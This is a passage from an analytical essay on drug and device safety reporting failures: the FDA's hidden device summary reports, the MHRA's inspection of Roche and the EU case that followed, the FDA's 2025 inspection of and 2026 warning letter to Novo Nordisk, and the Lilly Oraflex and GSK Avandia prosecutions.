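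The share of useful reports is also a poor way to compare companies. In this example the self-serving company scores highest, at 29%, because it withholds so many cases. An audit like the FDA's would rate it above the honest one. To tell them apart, someone would have to check the cases each company decided not to send.

These considerations make the FDA's different rules for trials and marketed drugs fairly sensible. In a trial, doctors watch every patient closely, the sponsor knows how many people took the drug, and there is often a comparison group. Single reports of common events therefore add little. Once a drug is on sale, there is usually no comparison group and few reactions are reported, so each report is more useful. The company also has sales to protect. Trial sponsors have a financial interest in their drugs too, so the causation test still relies on their honesty.

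### Device reports that the public could not see

A regulator can also reduce the volume by accepting summaries instead of individual reports. The FDA did this for medical devices from the late 1990s through its alternative summary reporting programme. Manufacturers with an exemption could send a private quarterly spreadsheet of common problems instead of filing each one in MAUDE, the FDA's public device database. The aim was to reduce paperwork and save time, according to Medical Device Network. The FDA said it had intended the programme for "well-known and well-characterized events" (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*).

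The FDA granted 108 exemptions, and manufacturers had filed more than six million reports under the programme by June 2019, according to MedTech Dive. In March 2019, Kaiser Health News (now KFF Health News) revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden files since 2016. The files covered about 100 devices, including surgical staplers and breathing machines. Manufacturers still had to report deaths in MAUDE, but not serious injuries.

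Most of the later reports were of injuries. In the first nine months of 2018, the FDA accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports under the programme, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation. Breast implants were a large part of the problem. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) showed in 2018 that their makers had used summary reporting to hide thousands of apparent injuries. The number rose to more than 350,000 after further FDA disclosures.

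These companies had not necessarily broken any rule, and the FDA had their reports, but doctors, patients and outside researchers did not. A surgeon who looked up a stapler in MAUDE could have found a reassuringly short list of reports, with no way of knowing that the rest were in a spreadsheet. Even if the problems were well known, outsiders could not see whether they were becoming more frequent.

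The FDA maintained that almost all the summary data since 2017 were already in MAUDE, apart from the breast implant spreadsheets. *Committed to Clarity*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the agency had asked manufacturers to file a public "companion" report alongside their summaries. This may partly explain the disagreement with the journalists. Even so, in June 2019 the agency formally ended the programme, revoked the exemptions and published the old reports.

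In 2018, the FDA began a successor programme that lets manufacturers of certain devices report some malfunctions in quarterly summaries. This time it publishes the summaries in MAUDE and does not allow them for deaths or serious injuries. It can also demand individual reports when it needs them to deal with a public health problem.

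## An inspection at Roche and 80,000 unexamined reports

In early 2012, inspectors from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) examined the safety records at the British headquarters of Roche, a Swiss drug company. The routine inspection took five days in January and three more around the end of February. The inspectors found about 80,000 patient reports that nobody at Roche had assessed to see whether they should go to regulators.

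The European Medicines Agency (2012) published the main figures that June. Roche had collected the reports in the United States through a patient support programme, and they included 15,161 reports of deaths. The inspectors also found faults in Roche's routine handling of safety information, including how it had evaluated and reported about 23,000 suspected reactions in its own reporting systems and about 600 from clinical trials.

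Genentech, an American company in the Roche group, ran the programme, called Access Solutions, to help doctors and patients with insurance cover and funding for its drugs. Contractors, including a McKesson company in Arizona, did some of the work. These details come from *Roche Registration Ltd v Secretary of State for Health* (Carr, 2014), a High Court judgment in a lawsuit that Roche later brought over the case. Dozens of drugs were involved, many of them for cancer (Cheng, 2012, *Medicine agency*).

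Roche said the failure to report "was not intentional", as quoted in Fox News' *Drug company Roche accused of not reporting possible drug side effects*. The MHRA decided in July 2012 not to refer its findings to the group that investigates possible crimes.

The figure of 80,000 makes the case sound worse than it was, because the reports had not been assessed and nobody knew how many described a side effect. The programme recorded every patient death, whatever the cause, because it managed patients' insurance payments and drug shipments. Many of the patients had cancer and would have died of it on any drug. A Roche spokesman later put the number at about 23,000, according to Fox News' *European Union clears Roche drugs after probe into lax safety reports*. This is a different 23,000 from the one in Roche's own reporting systems. Of these, 13,000 were fatal, according to PharmaTimes' *Roche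 Kadcyla OK, drugs cleared as safe after EU probe*. That deaths made up more than half fits a programme that recorded every death but had little reason to record minor problems such as rashes.

### Why nobody was counting the 15 days

If a nurse phoned Access Solutions to cancel a shipment because the patient had died, the operator would record the death, stop the delivery and close the insurance file. The record would contain everything a valid case needs, but the safety department would never see it. Roche had not put the programme's reports into its global safety database (Wise, 2012, *European drug agency criticises Roche for failing to report adverse reactions*). Nobody had therefore recorded a day zero for them, so no report could show up as late.

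The MHRA and Roche disagreed about whether the deadline had legally started. The MHRA held that McKesson and Genentech had received reports of adverse events and failed to pass them on, and that this put Roche in breach. It relied on European guidance under which the 15 days begin when the basic facts reach any of the company's staff or a contractor. Roche argued that the guidance was not law, and that only the company holding the EU authorisations had a duty to report. On that view, the 15 days began only when Roche Registration Limited, the British subsidiary that held them, received the information. Carr thought both of Roche's arguments were reasonable enough to deserve a hearing, but left them for the European Commission to decide.

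Under the MHRA's interpretation, thousands of deadlines had passed without anyone noticing, while under Roche's, none had started running. The MHRA's is a much better rule, because Roche's would let a drug company avoid the deadline by having a sister company or a contractor take the calls.

Neither of the usual forms of pressure would have exposed the problem. A comparison of dates like Ma and colleagues' would have missed these reports. The EU had been able to fine companies for reporting failures since 2007, but a fine deters people who know they might be breaking the rules, and if Roche's account is true, nobody there thought of an insurance helpline as a source of safety data. The threat of a fine might still have led Roche to search its commercial programmes for missed cases, but it had not done so by 2012.

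The law at the time gave Roche only a limited duty to search for adverse reactions. Companies had to report serious reactions that health professionals brought to their attention, and others of which they "may reasonably be expected to be aware". The second duty required some searching, but it covered only reactions inside the EU, and the patients in Access Solutions were American.

Stricter rules took effect in July 2012, a few months after the inspection. Roche's lawyers told the court that the new rules, unlike the old law, required companies to follow up valid cases, ask for missing details and seek medical confirmation of patients' accounts. MHRA inspectors now check how companies handle "solicited" reports, which come from programmes the company organises, as well as unprompted reports from patients and doctors.

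In mid-2013 Genentech found some 1.2 million additional Access Solutions records that might contain safety information, which an inspection and a year of repair work had missed. The MHRA inspected again that autumn, first at Roche's UK offices and then at Genentech in the United States, and made two more critical findings. It told the EMA that Roche had cooperated fully but had not been fully diligent in making the fixes it had promised.

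### What the missing reports showed

The EMA ordered Roche to evaluate all 80,000 reports and to send any reportable cases to the authorities immediately. The agency also reviewed whether the new information changed the case for using the drugs. The review covered 19 medicines with EU-wide approval, including the cancer drugs Avastin and Herceptin and the flu drug Tamiflu, as well as many that individual countries had approved.

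In November 2013 the European Medicines Agency announced that it had found no important new safety concerns. It said that the balance of benefits and risks had not changed for any of the drugs, and that patients should keep taking them as before. At the time, the MHRA's inspectors were still at Genentech and Roche was still sending data. But the agency reached the same conclusion in 2016, after further reviews, according to its *Infringement procedure against Roche*.

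This is good evidence that the missing reports had not hidden a large danger, but weaker evidence about smaller ones. An insurance record of a cancer patient's death probably contains little about the cause, and a modest rise in deaths from a drug's side effects could be hard to detect among thousands of cancer deaths. Reaching this answer also took about 20 months from the end of the first inspection. Doctors kept prescribing all of these drugs during that time, so if one had been dangerous, patients would have kept taking it.

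### Five years of proceedings and no fine

Regulation 658/2007, often called the Penalties Regulation, allows the European Commission to fine a drug company up to 5% of its EU turnover in the previous business year for an intentional or negligent breach. A company that gives misleading answers during the inquiry risks a separate fine of up to 0.5%. The regulation applies only to medicines with EU-wide approval. It covers 23 general obligations and eight more concerning children's medicines, according to *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017), an account of the case by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis.

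The EMA first investigates and sends a report to the Commission. If the Commission wants to go further, it sends the company a statement of objections, roughly a list of charges. The company can answer in writing and ask for a hearing before the Commission decides on a fine.

The case against Roche was the first under the regulation. The EMA opened it in October 2012, at the Commission's request, over the 19 medicines with EU-wide approval. The agency had never run such a case and employed no inspectors or enforcement officers of its own, so it borrowed an MHRA official to help write its report. The European Medicines Agency's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche* gives the rest of the timetable:

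- April 2014: the EMA sends its report to the Commission.
- July 2015: the Commission returns the file and asks for further examination of some facts.
- July 2016: the EMA sends an updated report.
- December 2017: the Commission closes the case.

The Commission never sent a statement of objections. Roche paid nothing, though it could have been fined up to $685 million, according to European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine*. The regulation had therefore produced no fines by the end of 2017, ten years after its adoption.

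Taylor (2017), in *European Regulatory Roundup*, quotes the Commission's reasons. Roche had "fully and explicitly recognized" the findings and taken steps that should prevent a repeat. The unassessed information also appeared not to have affected the balance of benefit and risk for any of the drugs, so there was "no actual risk to public health or patient safety".

Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, attacked the decision in *Drug companies enjoy impunity from EU authorities*. It blamed the regulation, which it said allows a fine only if the breach has "substantial consequences for public health" and the company doesn't cooperate. The text that Carr reproduces is less restrictive. Significant implications for public health are one of several grounds for a case, and a breach that affects more than one member state can also qualify. The Commission must consider cooperation when deciding on a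 fine, but it can still fine a company that cooperates. Prescrire was right that the outcome was lenient, but that was largely the Commission's choice.

The absence of harm is a poor reason for that choice. No one, including Roche, could have known the reports were harmless while they were unread. If a company can avoid a fine because its unread reports turn out to contain nothing alarming, it has less reason to read them.

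Roche's cooperation is a better reason, as the company's lawsuit against the MHRA helps to show. Roche complained that the inspectors had used the 2013 visit to gather evidence for the fining case without properly warning it. Peter De Veene, its qualified person for pharmacovigilance, testified that companies usually approach inspections openly and often accept findings without arguing. He said he would have been less deferential had he known how the EMA planned to use this one. Nicholas Phillips, who managed inspections for Roche's UK business, said he might have had lawyers sit in on interviews and would have wanted them to review documents before the inspectors got them.

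Roche lost. Carr found that the inspectors had told the company at the outset that their report might be used in the fining case, and that it was experienced enough to know this anyway. In December 2015 the Court of Appeal also held that the MHRA had acted lawfully, according to Monckton Chambers' *Medicines Regulator's Inspection of Roche was lawful, says Court of Appeal* (2015). De Veene and Phillips' general point is still believable, although they had an obvious interest in making it and Carr noted that Roche never identified anything it would have withheld. Roche itself identified the 80,000 reports during the first inspection, and a company whose lawyers vet every answer might not have volunteered the number.

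A large fine for the original oversight could therefore have made later inspections less productive. But if regulators never fine anyone, a company loses little by waiting for inspectors to find its mistakes. The MHRA's finding that Roche had been slow to make the fixes it promised would have been a better basis for a penalty. By then Roche knew about the problem, and a fine for the delay would not have punished the company for being open.

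### How European inspectors choose companies and grade what they find

The EMA coordinates inspections, but national regulators carry them out. The MHRA inspected Roche on the EU's behalf because Britain was then a member.

Regulators can't visit every company each year, so they pick those where a failure seems most likely or would do the most harm. The MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* for 2018/19 lists the factors: how new the company's drugs are, how large and complicated its safety operation is, how much it relies on contractors, and how it did in earlier inspections. Roche would score highly on several of these.

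European law lets inspectors arrive unannounced and examine premises and records, including those of contractors. They also check whether staff work as the company's master file describes. The file helps inspectors find the sources of safety reports that the company already knows about, but to find something like Access Solutions, they also have to ask who else at the company talks to patients.

After the visit, the company can comment on the inspectors' report and must propose corrections, which the inspectors may return to check. The inspectors grade each finding as critical, major or minor. A finding is critical if the problem harms patients' rights, safety or well-being, poses a potential risk to public health or seriously violates the rules. A finding can be critical without proof that anyone was hurt, so the critical findings at Roche were consistent with the later all-clear for its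 drugs.

In one recent case, the MHRA found that a company had failed to submit periodic reports for two active substances, and graded this as major. When inspectors returned, they found reports missing for four substances and raised the grade for the repeated failure to critical.

That example comes from the MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* (2023), which covers the year to March 2022 and is the latest listed in the MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance inspection metrics, 2009 to present*. The table compares it with the report of the same name for 2013/14, the year of the second Roche inspection.

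| | 2013/14 | 2021/22 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 56 | 32 |
| Critical findings | 19 | 6 |
| Major findings | 192 | 72 |
| Minor findings ("other" in 2013/14) | 172 | 91 |
| Findings per inspection | 6.8 | 5.3 |

Every inspection in 2021/22 produced at least two findings. Five of the six critical findings involved the management of known risks, such as out-of-date patient leaflets, and the sixth was the missing periodic reports. None concerned the collection or reporting of individual cases.

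The number of inspections has fallen since 2013/14, when there were 56. *A Deeper Dive into the MHRA Good Pharmacovigilance Practice (GPvP) Inspection Metrics*, a summary by the consultancy QbD Group, gives only 17 for 2022/23. Brexit probably explains part of the drop, since 19 of the 56 inspections were for the EMA's programme. Most of the 2021/22 inspections were also remote because of the pandemic.

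Of the 32 inspections that year, nine followed intelligence the MHRA had received and five followed earlier critical findings. These 14 triggered inspections produced four of the year's six critical findings, while the 18 routine ones produced two. The numbers are small, but they suggest that inspectors find more serious problems when they have a specific reason to visit. Whistleblowers can provide that reason, and QbD Group notes that the company then gets little or no warning. Relying on tip-offs alone would be a mistake, though, because someone has to recognise a problem before reporting it, and at Roche nobody recognised the problem until a routine inspection.

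## The FDA's 2025 inspection of Novo Nordisk

In April 2024 Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic, discovered that its US arm had been throwing out reports it should have sent to the FDA. The company marked the problem as solved on 19 December, but FDA inspectors who arrived 25 days later found it unresolved.

The inspectors worked at the company's US headquarters in New Jersey from 13 January to 7 February 2025. They examined reports on a sample of its drugs, including semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and, for weight loss, as Wegovy) and liraglutide, an older diabetes drug. On the last day they gave the company a Form 483, which lists FDA inspectors' observations. The form (FDA, 2025) lists more than 300 expedited reports that Novo had not sent before the inspection and more than 700 that it had sent late. The two groups may overlap, because Novo sent some of the missing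 reports during the inspection. The form gives no total, so nobody can calculate the share of Novo's reports that were late, which the FDA did calculate for Pfizer.

A Form 483 contains only the inspectors' observations. The FDA gave its own view on 5 March 2026, in its *Warning Letter* (2026) to the president of Novo's US arm. The letter doesn't accuse anyone of hiding reports on purpose.

The FDA did not say that Novo's drugs caused any of the deaths in the missing reports, as Bloomberg Law's *Novo Warned on Lax Reporting of Ozempic Side Effects, Deaths* (2026) noted. BioSpace's *Novo hit with FDA warning letter for unreported Ozempic safety signals* (2026) described two deaths and a suicide as "linked to Ozempic", but the FDA's documents show only that the patients were taking it.

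### How reportable cases went missing

Novo lost cases at several points between the first phone call and the FDA's database. In the examples below, the descriptions come from the letter and the dates from the Form 483, except that the dates for the suicidal thoughts case also come from the letter.

| Why the case stalled | What the reporter described | Received | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter thought the drug wasn't to blame | Disabling stroke, liraglutide | 10 October 2022 | Sent 834 days late |
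| Staff missed the patient identifier | Death, semaglutide | 20 December 2024 | Unsent until inspectors raised it |
| Nobody did the medical review | Suicidal thoughts, semaglutide | 9 December 2024 | Sent 43 days late |
| Reporter had not consented to follow-up | Death, semaglutide | 30 January 2024 | Closed without a report |
| Nobody followed up with the doctor | Suicide, semaglutide | 13 June 2023 | Still unsent in March 2026 |

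Novo rejected the stroke case under a written procedure that let staff reject a report if the person who made it believed the drug was unrelated to the event. The patient had said that liraglutide did not cause the stroke. The US rule requires a report anyway, which is sensible here because a patient has no way of knowing what caused a stroke. Trial sponsors who filter cases by cause at least apply medical judgement, whereas Novo's procedure relied on the caller's opinion.

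Novo noted in its analysis that the procedure was consistent with foreign regulators' rules but not with the US rule. The procedure resembles the European rule, and a global company has an obvious reason to want one procedure for every country. To comply with US law, though, a single procedure would have to accept every event at the start and remove the unrelated ones only from reports to regulators that don't want them.

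Staff also voided cases for lacking an identifiable patient, one of the four elements of a valid report, even though the identifier was in the company's own source documents. The inspectors found this by checking those documents. Their form lists six cases that had all four elements but Novo had judged invalid: a seizure, a liver injury and four deaths.

A second procedure made such gaps harder to repair. It barred staff from contacting a patient or relative for more details unless that person had agreed to be contacted. If a call handler failed to record who had died, staff could not call back to ask without that consent. The requirement may have started as a privacy precaution, but the FDA's rules do not require such consent, and Novo conceded that it was unnecessary.

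Novo broke its own rules as well as the FDA's in handling the suicide case. A doctor told a company representative that a patient taking semaglutide had become depressed and died by suicide. The consent requirement did not apply to health professionals, and Novo's procedures called for two follow-up attempts whenever someone reported a death. The company had no record of making either. When the FDA sent its letter, almost 33 months after the doctor's report, Novo had still not submitted the case, possibly because it didn't know who the patient was.

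Novo also put some serious and unexpected events in periodic reports instead of expedited ones, as Pfizer had done with reports of suicide among Chantix users. It did not send an expedited report for one of these events until January 2025, 1,443 days late. Its periodic reports also omitted at least ten serious events that were already on the label.

All of these faults reduced the number of reports that reached the FDA on time. This pattern partly reflects what the inspectors were looking for, since they had no reason to list reports that the company had sent unnecessarily. It may also reflect that Novo had little incentive to look for faults of this kind.

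### The call-centre contractors

Contractors took many of the calls. In May 2023 Novo made one of them responsible for identifying adverse events at its call centre, and the form's wording suggests that the company already knew of weaknesses in contractor training. More than 480 reports of serious and unexpected adverse events from the next five months reached the FDA late. The ten examples on the form were 90 to 322 days late.

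Novo noticed the problem itself. It replaced the contractor in October 2023, opened an internal investigation that December and prepared new training material. By May 2024, well before the inspection, it had sent all ten example reports. This is roughly what a regulator would want a company to do after finding a bad contractor.

Switching contractors did not solve the problem. Under the new contractor, staff kept voiding cases whose patient identifiers were available. The report of the semaglutide death in the table arrived 14 months after the switch. The first contractor's poor work therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the FDA held Novo responsible, since it had to supervise whoever took the calls. Novo has since drafted instructions for checking cases against source documents, which suggests that it had not been doing so reliably.

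A company that relies on a contractor usually sees only what the contractor enters in the database. If the entry has no patient identifier, rejecting the case looks correct. Someone has to listen to the call or read the original notes to see the mistake. By checking even a small random sample of rejected cases this way, Novo would probably have found that the second contractor was repeating the first one's errors.

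### One case from December to February

The report of suicidal thoughts shows how a case could stall even after staff had accepted it. The dates below come from the FDA's letter, and the day counts are calculated from those dates.

- **9 December 2024 (day 0):** a consumer tells Novo of suicidal thoughts while taking semaglutide.
- **16 December (day 7):** the case enters medical review, two days earlier than Novo's procedure requires.
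- **19 December (day 10):** the procedure's limit for finishing the review passes.
- **24 December (day 15):** the FDA's deadline passes.
- **13 January 2025 (day 35):** the inspectors arrive.
- **3 February (day 56):** a reviewer examines the case, after the inspectors have pointed it out.
- **5 February (day 58):** Novo submits the report, 43 days late.

The case spent 49 of the 58 days waiting for a reviewer. The other steps took nine days, so Novo could have met the deadline comfortably if someone had reviewed the case when it arrived. The procedure set a time limit for the review, but apparently nothing happened when a case exceeded it. Novo responded by checking every day which cases were waiting at each stage. That sounds sensible, but the FDA complained that the company had not explained why cases were delayed or whether its other drugs had the same problem.

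The Form 483 has different dates for this case. It records that Novo received the information on 8 November and submitted the report on 4 February, 74 days late. The report was late under both sets of dates, but the letter's are probably more accurate because it came later and describes the case in more detail.

### Why Novo's own investigation did not suffice

When a pharmaceutical company departs from the rules or its own procedures, it calls this a deviation, investigates the cause and records its response. Novo opened a deviation investigation on 29 April 2024, after finding that staff and a contractor had rejected reportable cases as "incidental" or "incidental and unrelated". The failures dated back to September 2020, more than three and a half years earlier.

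In its investigation, Novo correctly identified the procedure on unrelated events as a root cause and recognised that it conflicted with US rules. The company then withdrew the old versions of the procedure, but the replacement, which took effect on 3 October 2024, still excluded events that the reporter thought were unrelated. Novo issued this replacement while the investigation was still open, and closed the investigation in December.

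Novo also closed it without confirming that it had sent the FDA all the cases it had wrongly rejected. The inspectors found that some were still missing. The company later said it had submitted the last of them by 6 February 2025, the day before the inspection ended, but the FDA could not verify this because Novo didn't provide the case numbers and dates for all of them.

Someone could easily have caught both omissions by reading the definition in the new procedure or comparing the list of rejected cases with the list of submitted ones. Novo seems to have treated replacing a document as proof that it had solved the problem. A better test would have been to wait a month or two, sample new calls in which the reporter blamed something other than the drug, and check whether those cases reached the FDA.

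European rules require a company to keep an audit finding in its master file until it has fixed the problem. That might not have helped much here, because Novo believed, or at least recorded, that it had fixed this one. An inspector who relied on a list of open problems would have missed it. The FDA's inspectors found it because they examined a problem the company had closed.

### Novo's response

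Novo first responded to the FDA in writing on 3 March 2025 and sent seven updates over the following ten months. It said it had rewritten its procedures, removed the consent fields from its computer systems and begun searching old cases for others it should have reported. It planned to have its own health professionals, instead of contractors, receive safety reports. It also hired a consultant to review every closed deviation in its pharmacovigilance work back to June 2017, to address the problem of investigations that ended too early.

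The FDA acknowledged this work but called the response inadequate, mostly because it lacked detail. For instance, Novo said it would set up teams to train and oversee its contractors but didn't say what those teams would do. The agency wrote that the company's explanations and the violations together "suggest systemic failures", and that it had "serious concerns" about Novo's entire range of products. It asked for the cause, impact and current status of each major deviation since 2021 that might affect reporting, and for the results of any checks on whether the fixes had worked.

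In a statement five days later, Novo Nordisk (2026) said the letter "largely seeks additional details" and contained no conclusions about the quality or safety of its medicines. Both points are fair, but the statement does not mention the FDA's remark about systemic failures. Anna Windle, who runs clinical development and regulatory affairs for Novo in the United States, said the company was confident it would resolve the matter to the FDA's full satisfaction.

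### How the FDA inspects safety reporting

The visit to Novo was part of a standing programme of inspections for drugs already on the market. A team at the FDA's drug centre chooses the companies each year, and local investigators can't start one of these inspections on their own initiative. *Postmarketing Drug Safety Compliance*, an FDA presentation (Kothary, 2020), lists what the team considers. A company is more likely to be chosen if it sells new or high-risk drugs, if many patients take its products, or if the FDA has never inspected its safety reporting. The team also looks at complaints, recalls, corporate changes, earlier inspections and information from regulators abroad.

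The FDA normally announces these inspections in advance. Under its staff instructions, the *Postmarketing Adverse Drug Experience (PADE) Inspections Compliance Program* (2022), investigators check whether the company monitors everywhere a report might arrive, such as patient support programmes, its own social media pages, lawsuits and product complaints. They compare a sample of submitted reports with the source documents and ask for an explanation of each late one. They also examine how the company supervises its contractors. The 15-day reporting period begins when a contractor has the four elements of a valid report. British inspectors took the same position against Roche.

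Afterwards the drug centre puts the inspection into one of three classes. "No action indicated" means the investigators found nothing that justified further steps. "Voluntary action indicated" means they found violations but the FDA left the company to correct them. "Official action indicated" means the violations were serious enough to recommend regulatory action, such as a warning letter. The figures below come from the FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2023 Metrics* and *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics*. Each fiscal year ends on 30 September.

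| Fiscal year | Inspections | No action | Voluntary action | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 97 | 55 | 40 | 2 |
| 2018 | 81 | 51 | 30 | 0 |
| 2019 | 78 | 48 | 30 | 0 |
| 2020 | 36 | 29 | 7 | 0 |
| 2021 | 16 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| 2022 | 35 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| 2023 | 35 | 29 | 6 | 0 |
| 2024 | 77 | 61 | 16 | 0 |

The numbers from 2020 are low because the FDA paused most visits that year during the pandemic. The agency counts an inspection in the year it decides its classification, so some of the 77 counted for 2024 may have taken place earlier.

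Over the eight years, 142 of the 455 inspections (31%) ended in voluntary action and two in official action. Two is very few for a programme that selects companies partly because it expects to find problems. Most companies may have had only small problems, or the FDA may have set a high threshold for official action. It's unclear from the table which is true, because it doesn't show how many reports each company had missed.

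All four observations on Novo's Form 483 match items on the FDA's list of frequent findings for 2024: inadequate written procedures, late or missing expedited reports, failure to investigate serious cases promptly, and individual cases missing from periodic reporting. Novo probably differed from other companies with these findings in the number of reports it missed and the failure of its earlier fixes. The FDA instructs its staff to weigh the extent of the violations, whether they were repeated or deliberate, and what the company has done to correct them.

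This part of the FDA rarely sends warning letters to drug companies. Its inspections of safety reporting belong to a wider programme that mainly checks clinical research. All ten of that programme's warning letters in 2025 went to doctors who run trials, according to *FDA BIMO inspection trends* by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

### Thirteen months from inspection to letter

The FDA took 391 days from the end of the inspection to send its letter. Li and Gibbs (2025), in *Inside Warning Letters*, examined 3,678 FDA warning letters issued since January 2020 and found an average gap of 124 days. The agency's manual implies about 30 working days. Novo's letter took about three times as long as the average, but the average is only a rough benchmark for a four-week inspection of a large drug company, because it covers everything from tobacco to food and includes some letters that followed a website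 review instead of a visit.

Novo's eight submissions may explain some of the delay, because the FDA had to read each one. The last arrived on 15 January 2026, seven weeks before the letter. When asked about the gap, Novo said it could not speak for the FDA.

The delay probably didn't slow the repairs much, since Novo had the Form 483 from the day the inspection ended and responded within a month. It mattered more to people outside the company, such as doctors who prescribed semaglutide in 2025 and had no warning letter from which to learn that the public database might be missing reports of deaths.

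By early December 2026 the FDA had apparently taken no further public action over the inspection, and had not sent a close-out letter, which confirms that a company has corrected its violations. The lack of a letter is weak evidence about Novo's progress, because Li and Gibbs found close-out letters for only 11.7% of the warning letters they examined, and those took an average of 486 days. At that pace, Novo's would arrive in July 2027.

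Under the FDA's instructions, staff should consider asking a court for an injunction if a later inspection finds that serious violations have continued. Staff should refer a company to the agency's criminal investigators if they have evidence that it submitted false information or failed to send required reports of serious events. So far Novo has had to answer letters and pay for its own corrections, and it said in March that it did not expect the warning to affect production or its financial forecasts.

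## Penalties: Eli Lilly in 1985 and GlaxoSmithKline in 2012

Some failures to report harm have led to criminal convictions in the United States, not only warning letters. In 1985 the drug company Eli Lilly pleaded guilty to charges that included reporting harm from its arthritis drug Oraflex too late, and paid $25,000. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) pleaded guilty to leaving safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia out of reports to the FDA, and paid $242.6 million for that offence. Even the second fine was probably too small to deter a company that weighed lost sales against the risk of getting caught.

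### What Lilly knew about Oraflex

Lilly sold Oraflex in Britain before the FDA approved it. From early 1981, Lilly's British arm received unpublished reports of jaundice and of liver and kidney problems in patients taking the drug. The dates below come from the Justice Department's account, as summarised in Pink Sheet's *Lilly Oraflex Adverse Reaction Reporting Was Limited to Cases Published*.

- **February 1982:** Lilly's British arm has reports of two deaths.
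- **7 April:** it learns of three more.
- **19 April:** the FDA approves Oraflex.
- **8 May:** the British Medical Journal publishes an article on the five deaths.
- **10 May:** Lilly tells the FDA about them.
- **23 June:** Lilly knows of about 50 unpublished liver and kidney reactions in Britain and has told the FDA about none of them.
- **22 July:** Lilly gives the FDA a one-page table of 17 unpublished cases from abroad.
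- **5 August:** Lilly withdraws the drug worldwide.

Lilly therefore knew of all five deaths before the FDA approved the drug, but did not report them until after the journal had described them. The company was reporting foreign cases only if they had appeared in a medical journal. This is a bad criterion, because articles take time to appear and doctors never write up most of the reactions they see.

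According to the Justice Department, at least 26 Americans taking Oraflex died of liver or kidney failure, and more than 200 others had liver or kidney failure but survived. The Los Angeles Times' *Eli Lilly Pleads Guilty of Failure to Disclose Oraflex-Linked Deaths* (1985) cites an FDA figure of 49 US deaths associated with the drug, which presumably includes deaths from other causes.

It is less clear that prompt reports would have prevented these deaths. According to the Pink Sheet, Lilly told shareholders in a letter that it had reported six kidney or liver-kidney cases from clinical trials to the FDA before approval, and that the agency had not thought them noteworthy for this type of drug. Lilly also said that the FDA official mainly responsible for the approval would still have approved Oraflex, with the same wording on liver reactions. When Lilly proposed revising the label that spring,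 the FDA asked the company to wait for an advisory committee.

Lilly had an obvious interest in giving this account, but its claims about what the FDA knew and did are specific. They suggest that the agency might have been slow to act on the British deaths too. Still, Americans could buy Oraflex for only about three months, so delaying its launch by even a few weeks could have spared some of them from harm.

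### The charges against Lilly and its chief medical officer

Lilly pleaded guilty to 25 misdemeanours. Fifteen were for shipments of Oraflex whose labels lacked adequate warnings, and ten were for late reports of liver or liver-kidney reactions. The judge fined the company $1,000 for each, the most the law allowed. Ian Shedden, Lilly's former chief medical officer, pleaded no contest to 15 misdemeanours, accepting punishment without admitting guilt. He paid $15,000.

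In 1983 the FDA asked the Justice Department to find out whether Lilly had schemed to hide information. Prosecutors did not allege that it had, and the judge called the offences "totally and completely inadvertent". He could still convict because US drug law requires proof of intent for a felony but not for a misdemeanour. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court confirmed that this liability extends to executives who had the authority to prevent a violation and failed to use it.

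This makes it fairly easy to convict an executive, but prosecutors must first decide to charge one. Justice Department lawyers recommended charging four Lilly employees. The deputy attorney general, Lowell Jensen, chose to charge only Shedden, according to the Pink Sheet. A colleague who had relayed the recommendation called the question of charging some of the four "admittedly a close one".

Jensen defended the outcome as a milestone. He said the Lilly case and another over Selacryn, a blood pressure drug made by SK&F, were the first prosecutions of drug companies for failing to report adverse reactions since the 1962 amendments. He agreed that larger fines would deter better. Congress had by then raised the maximum fine to $100,000 per offence for offences committed after 1984. Under that limit, Lilly could have been fined up to $2.5 million.

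Private lawsuits were a bigger threat. In 1983 a jury ordered Lilly to pay $6 million in punitive damages over the death of an 81-year-old Alabama woman who had taken Oraflex. That was 240 times the criminal fine, although Lilly later settled the case for an undisclosed sum.

The FDA also rewrote its reporting rule in February 1985, six months before Lilly's plea. The new rule made clear that companies had to send expedited reports of foreign cases too. A company that held back unpublished British cases today would clearly violate it. This change probably improved reporting more than the fine did, because it clarified for every company what to send.

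### What GSK left out of its Avandia reports

Most of the $3 billion total in the GSK case had nothing to do with safety reporting, although news stories usually lead with that figure. The figures below come from the Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*.

| What GSK paid for | Type | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to report Avandia data to the FDA | Criminal | $242.6 million |
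| Promoting the antidepressants Paxil and Wellbutrin for unapproved uses | Criminal | $757.4 million |
| Misleading doctors about Avandia's safety | Civil | $657 million |
| Promoting several drugs for unapproved uses and paying kickbacks to doctors | Civil | $1,043 million |
| Reporting false prices to Medicaid | Civil | $300 million |

The fine for unreported data was 8% of the total. GSK admitted the criminal charges, but the civil claims remained allegations.

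GSK should have included the missing data in the annual reports it sent the FDA between 2001 and 2007. The data concerned certain studies of Avandia after its approval, including two that GSK had begun because European regulators were worried about the drug's effect on the heart. However, GSK had given the FDA the data in other forms, according to the Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012).

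GSK (2013) described the offence as "inadvertent omissions" about when certain studies had started and how they were progressing, and said that, according to the FDA, these had not affected the agency's evaluation of the drug. The lawyers Wisor, Trilling and colleagues (2012) also described the charge as a failure to report the "initiation or status" of studies. The prosecutors' phrase, "failure to provide clinical data regarding cardiovascular safety", sounds much worse. Both descriptions may be accurate, but GSK's plea is weak evidence that it hid a danger from the FDA. The case resembles Pfizer's handling of the Chantix suicides, where the agency had the cases but not where its staff would look for them.

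### How the heart risk became public

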